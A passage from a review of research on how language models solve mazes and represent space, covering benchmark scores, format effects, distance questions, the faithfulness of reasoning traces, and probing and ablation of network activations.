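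In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) gave these mazes to commercial and open-weight language models as character grids. Each model had to return the whole grid with the letter o on every square of the path. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried 200 mazes and solved none. In October, the researchers tested three newer models on 50 mazes each, with high reasoning effort and up to 100,000 output tokens per maze. Any shortest path counted as correct.

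| Model | Solved | Average output tokens | Average cost per maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 14,319 | $0.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 11,906 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12% | 11,457 | $0.12 |

With 50 mazes per model, the gap between 26% and 12% could be due to chance. Each solved maze cost about $1.00 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.12 with Opus 5.5 and $2.31 with GPT-6 Astra.

The rise from zero probably exaggerates how much the models improved in six months. In April, the same three models also solved none of 200 Snowflake Sudoku puzzles, a small variant of Sudoku with six digits. The October models solved 96% to 100% of a newer set of these puzzles, usually in a few thousand tokens. It would be surprising if GPT-5.4, which solved 91 of the MazeBench images around the time of the April test, could not solve any of the Sudoku puzzles. A short output limit or running the models without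 reasoning could have produced the zeros, but Davis and colleagues do not give the April settings.

The most common error in October was a route that reached the goal but was longer than necessary. Each model made this error on 14 to 21 of the 50 mazes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each solved 13 mazes, but if any valid route had counted, each would have solved at least 27 (54%). GPT-6.1 Sol would have solved at least 20 (40%).

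Finding a route takes less work than proving it is the shortest, which requires checking every branch up to that route's length. The models used less than 15% of their allowed tokens on average, so most of them probably stopped because they had found a plausible route, not because they ran out of tokens.

Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed, almost always because one row had 29 characters instead of 30. Such an answer fails even if the route is good. Even a model that drops a character from only one row in 70 will spoil about a third of its 30-row answers, assuming the rows are independent. Wen and colleagues found the same weakness when they had models copy long strings of repeated symbols. Asking for a list of moves would avoid the problem, although the model could then lose count of its steps along a straight corridor.

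Only a few answers went through walls or failed to connect the start to the goal, whereas models in the early experiments often ignored walls or began in the wrong cell. The remaining difficulties on Maze-Hard are mostly choosing the shortest of several routes and copying the grid accurately.

A small specialised network does much better. Davis and colleagues trained one with 1.8 million parameters on 1,000 of these mazes, and it found a shortest path in 99.8% of test mazes. They picked the version with the best test score, which slightly inflates the figure. Most of the network's few errors were also routes that were slightly too long.

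### Moving one step at a time

Einarsson's MazeEval can test models on large mazes without requiring long written answers. The model moves one step at a time, using coordinates, distances to the nearest walls and a record of where it has been. In 2025, Einarsson tested eight models on five mazes of each size from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15.

OpenAI's o3 solved all of them. In extra runs, it also solved a 30 by 30 maze but failed at 40 by 40. The next best models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved no maze larger than 12 by 12, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none larger than 8 by 8.

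Every failure was a loop, in which the model returned to the same cell until it reached the limit of ten visits. The model could have avoided this with a simple procedure of taking an unexplored passage if there was one and otherwise going back the way it came. In a maze without loops, this procedure enters a cell at most once through each of its passages, so at most four times. It also uses each passage at most twice, so it takes fewer than 2n² moves in an n by n maze, within the 3n² that Einarsson allows. The failing models had all the information this procedure needs, since the prompt listed the cells they had visited and what they had seen there. They could read the distances, since they rarely walked into walls, but they did not use the record to explore systematically.

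### The same mazes in Icelandic

Einarsson also ran the test in Icelandic, with the same mazes and translated instructions. The table shows the largest size at which each model solved at least one of the five mazes.

| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15 or more | 15 or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 8 |
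| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | none |

Only three of the eight models solved mazes three to four sizes smaller in Icelandic, though Einarsson describes this as typical. The difference between the languages was statistically significant overall, but not for individual models after Einarsson corrected for the number of comparisons.

The Icelandic result is a version of the format problem, because the coordinates and distances stay the same and only the words around them change. Worse exploration in Icelandic could mean that a model's map of the maze depends on the wording, or that the model has a good map but misunderstands the Icelandic instructions more often. The language effect isn't inevitable, since o3 solved every maze in both languages, but perfect scores would also hide any difference in its ability between the two.

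### Mazes the model cannot see

*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) describes small mazes that give the model even less information. The player knows only the size of the grid and the starting position, and has to find a key, use it to open a treasure chest and then leave through the exit. After each move, a sentence describes what happened, such as a wall blocking the way. Some mazes also have rivers that carry the player downstream and pits that lead to other pits, so the player can lose track of where it is.

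Potapov compared four inexpensive models with a program that moved at random. On the simplest 3 by 3 mazes, with a limit of 70 steps, GPT-4o Mini succeeded 11% of the time, the random program 24%, GPT-5 Mini 65% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Light 79%. On 5 by 4 mazes with rivers and pits, the random program succeeded 3% of the time within 200 steps, and none of the four models did better.

Stronger models did better on the 5 by 4 mazes, and better still when they could write notes to themselves before each move. GPT-5.5 went from about 30% to 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from about 40% to 70%. Potapov takes this as evidence that the models do not build the map internally, since the notes contain only what already follows from the history of moves. But the models may build part of the map internally and use the notes for further reasoning. Some of the gain could also be luck, since Potapov made only a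 few runs with these two models. The four cheaper models scored zero even with notes.

### Mazes with unexplained rules

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes a newer test of 50 mazes, in which finding a route is no longer the main obstacle. The model sees each maze from above and moves through it one action at a time. Many of the mazes contain keys, doors, switches or gates, and the prompt does not explain how they work.

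GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 50 mazes and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, all from the 15 mazes without a switch. Some of these took 77 to 89 actions, and route length was almost unrelated to how far either model got. In the other 35 mazes, the model had to stand on a switch and activate it to open a gate. GPT-6 Astra tried to pick up switches 63 times, as if they were keys, and never activated one while standing on it.

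These scores are therefore poor evidence about how well the models read or search a maze. GPT-6 Astra's failure to discover a rule may not reflect a general weakness either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model's results on unfamiliar games that also come without instructions. It used a compact shorthand to write down the rules it had worked out, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model could keep its earlier reasoning between requests in those games, but in the maze test it received only a summary of past events and the last few images, which may have made it harder to learn from experiments.

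Trial runs for the maze test, on 15 other mazes, also measured how much text helps. Three slightly older models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, solved 27 of 45 games when each image came with a written description of the current state, but only five without the description. So some strong models in 2026 still did much worse with images alone than with added text, at least in interactive play. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

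### Which early findings are out of date

In *Lost in the Grid*, the newest direct comparison of images and character grids, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models the same mazes in both formats. The models either wrote the whole route at once or gave at most three moves at a time and then saw the updated maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes that five of the models solved, with images first and character grids second.

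| Model | Whole route at once | Up to three moves at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| GPT-6.1 | 89 / 82 | 100 / 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14 / 49 | 47 / 84 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10 / 28 | 9 / 66 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 16 / 8 | 32 / 14 |

Random moves would solve about 7% of the mazes. The walls are placed randomly and a route does not have to be the shortest one to count, so the task is easier than MazeBench or Maze-Hard. But this is true of both formats, so the comparison between them is fair.

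Three early findings no longer describe the best models:

- Character grids are not a barrier on small mazes. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all of them, and GPT-6.1 solved 82% in a single answer.
- Images are not necessarily worse than text. GPT-6.1 did slightly better with images, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did about equally well with both.
- Success does not end at around 9 by 9 cells. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that size in step-by-step play in 2025, and the October 2026 models found routes through many of the 30 by 30 character grids.

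The early findings still apply to many smaller open models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved more than three times as many mazes from character grids as from images when it had to write the whole route at once. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct did better with images than with character grids, but it scored poorly with both. In a separate test, it usually failed to predict the result of a single move, even from text.

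Strong models can still misread pictures. When Zhang and colleagues drew the mazes in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 located only 43% of marked cells, and numbering the rows and columns raised this to 89%. *TuringSpace* (2026), a test based on interactive picture puzzles, includes a maze in which Qwen3.8-Max mistook an unbroken wall for an open corridor and repeated the mistake when it looked again. Models also have trouble drawing routes. In *Paint What You See* (2026), where models draw with brush strokes, GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on a simple maze, but no model solved the harder one.

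None of these newer tests includes adjacency lists, so they do not show whether the strongest models still do better with lists than with character grids. On small mazes, Gemini 3.8 Flash is already within about one point of a perfect score, so lists could improve its accuracy only slightly. The difference could be large on 30 by 30 mazes, because with a list the model would not have to copy the grid and count its columns. Nobody appears to have published maze results yet for the newest flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

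## Questions about distance and the reuse of earlier answers

Li and colleagues asked models several questions about distances in the same maze to test whether a model that can solve a maze keeps a map it can reuse. They conclude that the models mostly treated each question as a new problem. Their results are more mixed, because two of the four models seem to have used their earlier answers when a question was repeated.

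### Why testers ask which cell is closer

The standard question is whether cell A is closer to cell B than to cell C by path distance. In the 3 by 3 example, (0,0) is closer to (2,2), which is 4 steps away, than to (0,1), which is 7 steps away. There are 252 such questions about this maze (nine choices for A, each with 28 pairs for B and C), and a map containing the 36 distances between cells would be enough to answer them all.

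Coordinates alone are not much help. One of the 28 questions about (0,0) is a tie, because (2,0) and (2,2) are both 4 steps away. For the other 27, Manhattan distance, which is calculated only from coordinates, gives the right answer for 11, the wrong answer for 11 and a false tie for 5.

A model without a map could answer each question by running a new search, so Li and colleagues put several questions in one prompt and looked for signs that the later answers drew on the earlier ones.

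### The same question asked twice

In one of their tasks, the prompt contained a maze written as an adjacency list and four questions, the last identical to the first. The models had to answer each question with "True" or "False" and then explain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the repeated question the first and second time it appeared, for 50 mazes of each size.

| Model | 5 by 5 | 6 by 6 | 7 by 7 | 8 by 8 | 9 by 9 |
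|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 94 / 98 | 88 / 98 | 78 / 92 | 76 / 84 | 70 / 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 100 | 94 / 94 | 92 / 90 | 82 / 60 | 70 / 42 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 32 / 32 | 52 / 52 | 50 / 50 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 50 / 84 | 52 / 84 | 68 / 74 | 50 / 80 | 48 / 70 |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 50% to 84% when it was asked the same question again about the same 5 by 5 mazes, so it must have changed its answer for at least 17 of the 50 mazes. A likely cause is that the model first had to answer "True" or "False" before it had written any working, but when the question came up again, its first explanation was already in the text. If so, DeepSeek reused its written work, and whatever map it had inside the network at the start was not enough to get the answer right. Practice doesn't explain the rise, because DeepSeek averaged only 56% and 51% on the two questions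 in between.

Claude's two scores are identical at all five sizes. Independent coin flips would produce such a match about three times in a million, so Claude almost certainly repeated its earlier answers. It sometimes acknowledged this with phrases such as "From my previous analysis". But its answers were no better than chance, so it was consistent without an accurate map.

Gemini and GPT-5-mini did much better the first time. They may have reasoned in hidden tokens before answering, but the paper does not give those settings, and hidden reasoning would make Gemini's 8% on routes with the bare request hard to explain. Gemini's average accuracy rose over the four questions, from 81% to 82%, 85% and 89%. If it had started again each time, its accuracy on the repeated question should have stayed about the same, so the text it had already written probably helped.

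GPT-5-mini's accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 70% on the first question to 54%, 44% and 42% on the next three. A limit on output length could produce this pattern, because it would cut off the last answers first.

### Corners and centre

The other task had three questions about the corners of the maze and its centre. With A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left, D at the bottom right and M in the centre, the prompt asked:

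1. Is A closer to M than to B?
2. Is D closer to M than to C?
3. Is B closer to C than to M?

Li and colleagues told the models in the prompt that they could reuse earlier calculations. The researchers compared accuracy on question 3 with the average for questions 1 and 2, and treated a higher score on question 3 as a sign of reuse. The table shows percentages averaged over the five maze sizes.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Difference |
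|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.8 | 77.6 | 80.8 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.0 | 52.4 | 50.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 77.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 | −2.4 |

All four differences could easily be due to chance, since each average comes from only 250 mazes. Even larger differences would be hard to interpret, because question 3 may be easier or harder than the other two for reasons unrelated to reuse.

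A model could also do well on this task by ignoring the walls. In a straight line, every corner is closer to the centre than to any other corner, which suggests the answers True, True and False. The paper does not report how often those answers were right. If they usually were, this shortcut would help explain why Claude and DeepSeek scored 67% and 76% overall on this task but close to 50% on the first three questions of the other task.

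The maze in the paper's sample prompts is missing a passage between (2,0) and (2,1). With that passage restored, the maze shows how a model could reuse earlier answers. A is 4 steps from the centre, M, and 8 steps from B. The route from A to B goes through M, so B is 4 steps from M. B and C are opposite corners of a 5 by 5 grid, so they are at least 8 steps apart. B is therefore closer to M than to C, and the model can answer question 3 without a new search. But it has to remember the route, because the two distances alone would allow B to be anywhere from 4 to 12 steps from M. A model that ignored the walls would also answer all three questions correctly in this maze.

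The maze as printed is split into two unconnected parts of 15 and 10 cells, so the repeated question in the other sample prompt has no answer. The question is whether (4,3) is closer to (0,3) than to (1,3), and no route leads from (4,3) to either cell. With the passage restored, the distances are 10 and 11 steps, so the answer is "True", whereas Manhattan distance gives "False".

### Three measures of reuse

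Li and colleagues also compared the models' explanations for the earlier and later questions, using three measures.

Semantic coverage compares the embeddings of two explanations, e₀ and e₁, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The score is (1 + cos(e₀, e₁)) / 2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings. Identical embeddings score 1, and a cosine of 0, which usually means that the texts have little in common, scores 0.5. The scores in the paper's tables range from 0.81 to 0.98. A high score is poor evidence that a model reused anything from an earlier answer, because DeepSeek scored 0.81 to 0.86 when it answered the same question twice, but 0.93 to 0.96 on the corner questions, which were all different.

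ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and compares its length with the length of the texts. Take these three explanations:

```
(0,0) to (2,2) takes 4 steps
(0,0) to (0,1) takes 7 steps
True, as before
```

The first two share four of their six words in order, which gives a score of 0.67, even though they describe different routes. The third shares no words with the others and scores 0, although it is the only one that refers to an earlier answer. Gemini wrote out its whole search again when the question was repeated, and scored 0.57 to 0.85. DeepSeek usually gave just the answer the second time and scored 0.08 to 0.27.

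For the third measure, another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored from 0 to 100 how much of the information in the first explanation also appeared in the last. A complete recalculation would get full marks. Gemini scored 90 to 97, higher than Claude, which referred back to its earlier work and scored 85 to 88. Scores on the corner questions were never above 24, but those questions required different routes, and the judge also had to assess whether the last explanation combined the two earlier ones.

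ROUGE-L scores help explain why GPT-5-mini scored only 4% on the corner questions about 9 by 9 mazes. On the two smallest maze sizes, where it got nearly everything right, its ROUGE-L score was about 0.6. Suppose every failure on larger mazes was a missing answer replaced by the same stock text, and the remaining explanations still scored 0.6. The average scores for the three largest sizes would then be 0.82, 0.93 and 0.98, close to the reported 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99. If this is what happened, GPT-5-mini was right nearly every time it gave a readable answer, and its low scores are not evidence of how well it understands distance.

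### Does starting again mean there is no map?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that Claude and DeepSeek showed signs of reusing earlier answers on the repeated question. On the corner questions, they found such signs only in Gemini, which sometimes wrote remarks like "From the previous BFS, we already found this". They conclude that the models worked on most questions from scratch and did not build up knowledge of the maze.

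But a model that writes out a calculation again may still have a map. The prompts asked for a separate explanation for each question, and a person filling in the form might also repeat the working to make each answer complete. Reuse would have saved little work, because a single search from B answers question 3 about the corners. A model could also use an earlier result inside the network without mentioning it.

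Asking the repeated question on its own in a new prompt would give a baseline. If a model did better when the question came at the end of the series, or did equally well while writing out less work, the earlier questions must have helped. The comparison would not show whether the model used an internal map or the text of its earlier answers.

### Distances without walls

Some wrong answers may come from comparing distances badly, even when the model locates everything correctly. Bai and colleagues tested this on character grids with no walls, which require no search. Each grid contained the letters A to G and an X, and the model had to name the letters closest to and farthest from the X. The answer to their printed example fits straight-line distance, because two letters tie for farthest by Manhattan distance.

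| Model | Five smallest grids | Five largest grids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 96% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 100% | 16% |

The grids ranged from 10 by 10 to 200 by 200. About half of each model's errors were mathematical, and the models misplaced letters more often as the grids grew. On the largest grids, Claude did better without extended reasoning, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

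These models are now old, and the grids are much larger than the mazes Li and colleagues used. Models given Li and colleagues' adjacency lists also don't have to locate anything on a grid. Still, the results show that a model can answer a distance question wrongly because it misread the positions or made an arithmetic error, as well as because its map is faulty. Asking for the two path distances as numbers before the verdict would help to separate these causes.

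### Does written reasoning show how a model got its answer?

A model's explanations can show whether it reused earlier answers only if they reflect what the model did. In the distance tasks, the explanations came after the answers, so they are weak evidence of how the model reached those answers. Even reasoning that comes before an answer may have little to do with how the model reached it.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training networks to write out a search before giving a route. They used A*, which is similar to breadth-first search but first explores the cells with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and Manhattan distance to the goal. The written record of the search, or trace, lists each cell with those two numbers. In the 3 by 3 example, with the start at (0,0) and the goal at (2,2), the entry for (1,1) would list 2 for the steps taken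 and 2 for the distance left. A program can check every line of such a trace, which is impossible with ordinary prose.

The researchers trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. One network learned from routes alone, one from correct traces followed by routes, and one from swapped traces, where each maze had another maze's trace but its own correct route. They also trained Qwen3-8B, an existing language model, in the same three ways on 50,000 mazes. The table shows the percentage of valid routes on new perfect mazes like those in training, and on perfect mazes with longer corridors.

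| Training text | Network from scratch: same kind | Network from scratch: long corridors | Qwen3-8B: same kind | Qwen3-8B: long corridors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 98.0 | 76.6 |

For the networks trained from scratch, traces of the wrong maze ("swapped" traces) helped about as much as correct ones. The network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it gave a valid route through 83% of the mazes. On mazes with loops and randomly placed walls, networks trained on that kind of maze did much better with swapped traces than with correct ones (89% against 56%), and the advantage remained when the researchers repeated the training from a different random starting point.

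Networks trained on correct traces also sometimes gave a valid route after an invalid trace. This happened in 2% to 19% of their valid routes, depending on the kind of maze used in training. Further training that rewarded only correct routes raised accuracy on the mazes with loops from 56% to 89%, but the share of valid routes with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that traces can improve accuracy without meaning what they appear to mean. This is convincing for the networks trained on swapped traces. Their traces described a different maze from the one in the prompt, so the network must have computed the route internally from the prompt's maze. A network may therefore have an internal map even when its explanation is irrelevant, and a correct explanation does not prove that it has one.

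The results for Qwen3-8B are less favourable to this argument, although the researchers call them largely consistent with it. On the long-corridor mazes, correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points over training on routes alone, while swapped traces made almost no difference, so the content of the traces did matter for this model. The researchers also point out that the model may have seen similar mazes before, which would explain why it did so well on the familiar kind after training on routes alone.

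A follow-up in arithmetic suggests that a trace's content matters more when a problem needs many steps in sequence. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a team that included two researchers from the maze study, trained small networks on word problems whose solutions a program could check. With swapped traces, the networks solved nearly every problem of up to four operations. On problems of 15 operations, accuracy was 20% with swapped traces, 25% with no traces and 99% with correct ones. Always answering zero would score about 15%. The researchers suggest that swapped traces did better in mazes because the unfamiliar mazes changed the pattern of walls within a grid of fixed size, whereas harder arithmetic problems require longer calculations.

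Training on correct traces did not guarantee valid traces here either. On problems with 23 operations, longer than any in training, 32% of correct answers followed an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to the strongest models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both studies, compares written reasoning to mumbling words to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses critical papers from the summer of 2025 and says that a problem reported by researchers at Apple no longer affects GPT-5.5 and later models. His reply does not address the maze experiments. Commercial developers also keep their models' raw reasoning private, so outsiders cannot check it line by line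 as Valmeekam and colleagues did.

Testers can still change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports such a test on models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models were right 95% and 99% of the time when reasoning with errors ended with the right answer, but only 40% and 35% of the time when correct reasoning ended with a wrong one. They mostly followed the stated answer, and the same tendency may explain why Claude kept repeating its earlier answers about distance.

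A similar test with mazes would have to leave out the final answer and alter one distance in a written search, for example by changing the 7 steps between (0,0) and (0,1) to 3. A model that relied on the text would then answer that (0,0) is closer to (0,1) than to (2,2). If it still chose (2,2), it must have used the maze itself or something stored inside the network.

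## Evidence from inside the networks

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show what its network has stored, so some researchers read and edit the network's internal activations. Small networks trained only on mazes or grids can store a maze's passages or the coordinates of a grid, and editing the stored passages changes the routes the networks produce. General language models also contain partial maps, but most of those found so far are specific to one format, and there is much less evidence that the models use them.

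### Reading a fact and changing it

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use. A probe is a small model researchers train to read one fact from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network stores the wall between (0,0) and (0,1) in the 3 by 3 example. The researcher runs the network on many mazes, some with that wall and some without, and looks for weights that make the total close to 1 when the wall is there and close to 0 when it isn't. If the same weights also work on new mazes, the activations contain the information. For a quantity such as a row number, the usual score is

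R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ is the probe's estimate and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always gives the average scores 0. Anything worse than that has a negative score.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. The prompt describes every passage, so the activations are bound to contain traces of that description, even if later layers don't use them. A probe more complex than a weighted sum can also compute the information from simpler information in the activations, so the network may never have computed it.

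To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Ablation removes part of the activations, for example by setting some of them to zero. It can also remove a single direction. If h is the activation and v is a direction of length 1, replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes the component of h along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Patching replaces activations with ones recorded from another prompt. If a researcher edited the activations to encode a passage between (0,0) and (0,1), and the network then went straight across instead of taking the seven-step detour, the encoded passage must have affected its choice.

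Edits can mislead too. If an edit has no effect, the network may have used another copy of the information or reread it from the prompt. If accuracy drops, the edit may have damaged something else, such as the ability to give a readable answer. Good experiments therefore include random edits of the same size and tests on unrelated tasks.

### Networks trained only on mazes

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mazes written as adjacency lists. The larger of the two they studied most closely had 9.6 million parameters and learned to solve mazes with forks. The researchers trained a linear probe for each possible wall, using the activation of a single token, the marker after which the network begins to write its path. By the second layer, these probes could reconstruct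 whole mazes, though they left out or added some walls. During training, accuracy on new mazes rose sharply at about the time the probes became able to read the walls.

This timing suggests that the stored maze helped the network, but the researchers did not test this by editing the stored maze. The network also broke the rules in mazes that the probes could read. On new 6 by 6 perfect mazes, it reached the goal 99% of the time, but only 84% of its paths kept to open passages.

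Early attempts to change such networks' routes by editing their activations along a probe's direction had little success. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason and a method that did change the routes. They studied two networks of about 19 million parameters, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of perfect mazes. The adjacency lists have a semicolon after each pair of connected cells. In the first layer, several attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) copy the two cells into the activation at the semicolon, so that a single activation represents each passage.

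The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after that layer. This second network learns to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large set. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require researchers to choose in advance which facts to look for. The maze networks behaved as before when their activations were replaced with the rebuilt ones, so the features had captured the information the networks needed.

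One network had a single feature for each passage, while the other had two, one specific to the passage and one shared by all passages. The shared feature would explain the earlier failures, because an edit along one probe's direction would also disturb it.

To test whether the networks used these features, Spies and colleagues switched each one on or off in 200 mazes. The edits could make a network follow a route that fit the edited maze instead of the maze in the prompt. Switching a passage on worked better than switching one off, perhaps because later layers could still get the passage's two cells from the prompt. The networks could also handle more passages than the training mazes had if the researchers switched on the extra features directly. They failed when the same passages were listed in a longer prompt, so the limit was in reading the list rather than in using the stored maze.

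This is strong evidence that a network can store a maze and use it to choose a route. But the researchers found a stored set of passages, which is the same information the adjacency list had provided. The features may not include the maze's layout. Because the networks had learned only one format, the experiment could not test whether they would store the same maze in the same way when it was written in a different format.

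### Wandering and planning

A network can also store positions that the text never states. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained three networks with the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. The text described walks through 4 by 4 grids with no inner walls. Each cell had a random two-letter name, new for every grid, and a walk was written in the form "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

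The first network learned to predict the next step of random walks. The second was given a walk that visited every cell once and learned to output the shortest path between two cells. The third was a copy of the second, trained further on partial random walks instead of complete walks.

In the wandering network, a linear probe could read each cell's coordinates from layer 8 of 12 with an R² of about 0.93. The researchers then set the activations of all earlier direction words to zero at different layers. When they did this in the early layers, the network almost never completed a loop of 4 to 12 steps. When they did it at layer 8 or later, the network always completed the loop, because it had already combined the directions into a position and no longer needed the words.

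The two shortest-path networks depended on the direction words throughout and showed no such switch. Neither had a clear coordinate map, though the third network had a noisy grid-like pattern. The second network's activations were almost identical for cells that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. It solved every problem of the kind it had trained on, but on 5 by 5 grids it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite edge. The third found 78% of them, so a network can generalise to some extent without a clear map.

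Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that exploration encourages maps and goal-directed training encourages shortcuts. Another difference in the training could explain the result. The wandering network had to predict every step of its walks, whereas the other two learned only from the path at the end, so working out a position at each step was less useful to them.

Even the wandering network sometimes used a heuristic instead of its map. After two or three steps, it tended to reverse the last move, which is always legal, and its accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30, as the bias towards reversing disappeared. The same network can therefore contain both, and the prompt affects which one it uses.

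All of these networks learned by predicting the next token, as language models do, so that kind of training doesn't prevent a network from building and using a map. The results don't settle whether general language models do this, because these networks trained only on mazes or grids, in a single format, and in the two maze studies each cell had its own token. A general model learns from text of every kind, so its training does much less to encourage a map for mazes in particular.

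### An open grid in six formats

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, tested directly whether a general language model stores space in the same way when the format changes. The model had to move an agent to a goal on a 5 by 5 grid without walls, one step at a time and within a step limit. The prompt gave the two positions in one of six formats:

- coordinates, in JSON or in chess notation
- a character grid, made of symbols or of words
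- sentences, describing the grid by rows or by columns

Six of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, made 100 attempts with each format. With every format except JSON, the two smallest succeeded about 10% of the time, no better than random moves. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the goal in 66% of attempts with JSON coordinates and 30% with the symbol grid, its best format apart from coordinates. It succeeded less than 20% of the time with the word grid and with the column descriptions. The two largest models scored above 74% with every format, and the 90-billion-parameter model reached 98% with JSON.

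The advantage of coordinates may not carry over to mazes, where walls make it unreliable to choose a move by comparing numbers. On an open grid, that comparison is enough, because moving right is correct whenever the goal's x is larger than the agent's.

Martorell then trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations to identify which cells held the agent and the goal. In every layer and every format, these probes did better than probes trained on shuffled data. But they mostly failed when trained on one format and tested on another. In some cases R² was so far below zero that the published chart cuts off at −15. Performance fell less between formats of the same kind, such as JSON and chess notation. Even in the last layer, where transfer was better than average, only probes tested on their own format did significantly better than chance.

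The formats may still have related maps despite scores this low. If changing the format shifted every activation by the same amount, a probe's estimates would all be wrong even though the arrangement of the cells had stayed the same. Subtracting each format's average activation before the test would remove this shift.

Martorell also examined single units, the individual numbers in an activation. None of them responded to one particular cell in all six formats, as place cells in a rat's brain respond to one location. Some units did track broader facts in all six:

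| What the unit's activity tracked | Units shared by all six formats |
|---|---|
| The agent's x coordinate | 448 |
| The agent's y coordinate | 258 |
| Whether the agent was at the border | 373 |
| Whether the chosen move brought the agent closer to the goal | 286 |

The overlap is too large to be chance, since only 12 units matched for the correct move when Martorell shuffled the units between formats, compared with the actual 286. Those 286 units were also more active on 200 spatial questions unrelated to the grid than on 200 non-spatial ones. Neither randomly chosen units nor the units that tracked position showed this difference.

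Some shared units may not store anything spatial, though. The model answers with the same four words in every format, and an agent at the left edge usually has to go right. A unit that tracked whether the next word was "RIGHT" would therefore correlate with the x coordinate in all six formats. Similarly, a unit that appears to track correct moves might instead reflect the model's confidence. Shuffling the units does not rule out either explanation.

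Martorell also silenced the 286 units while the model worked with JSON coordinates. The model succeeded in 55% of attempts, compared with 59% when intact and 62% with the position units silenced. Both changes are smaller than the 7-point gap between the intact model's score in this test and its 66% in the first experiment. Martorell also silenced every unit that tracked correct moves in JSON, but these made up 59.7% of the total, and the model could no longer write coherent answers.

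Researchers who think that models rely on representation-specific heuristics can point out that the probes did not transfer and that silencing the shared units had little effect. Those who think that models have an abstract map can cite the shared units themselves and argue that the ablation was a weak test. The network may hold several copies of the same information, and Martorell silenced the units only in JSON, the model's best format, where format-specific information may have been enough.

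Martorell takes the middle position that the model's map is mostly specific to the format but has some abstract parts. Silencing the shared units in the other five formats would test this better, preferably in one of the larger models, because the 8-billion-parameter model has little accuracy to lose in some of those formats.

### A labyrinth in six formats

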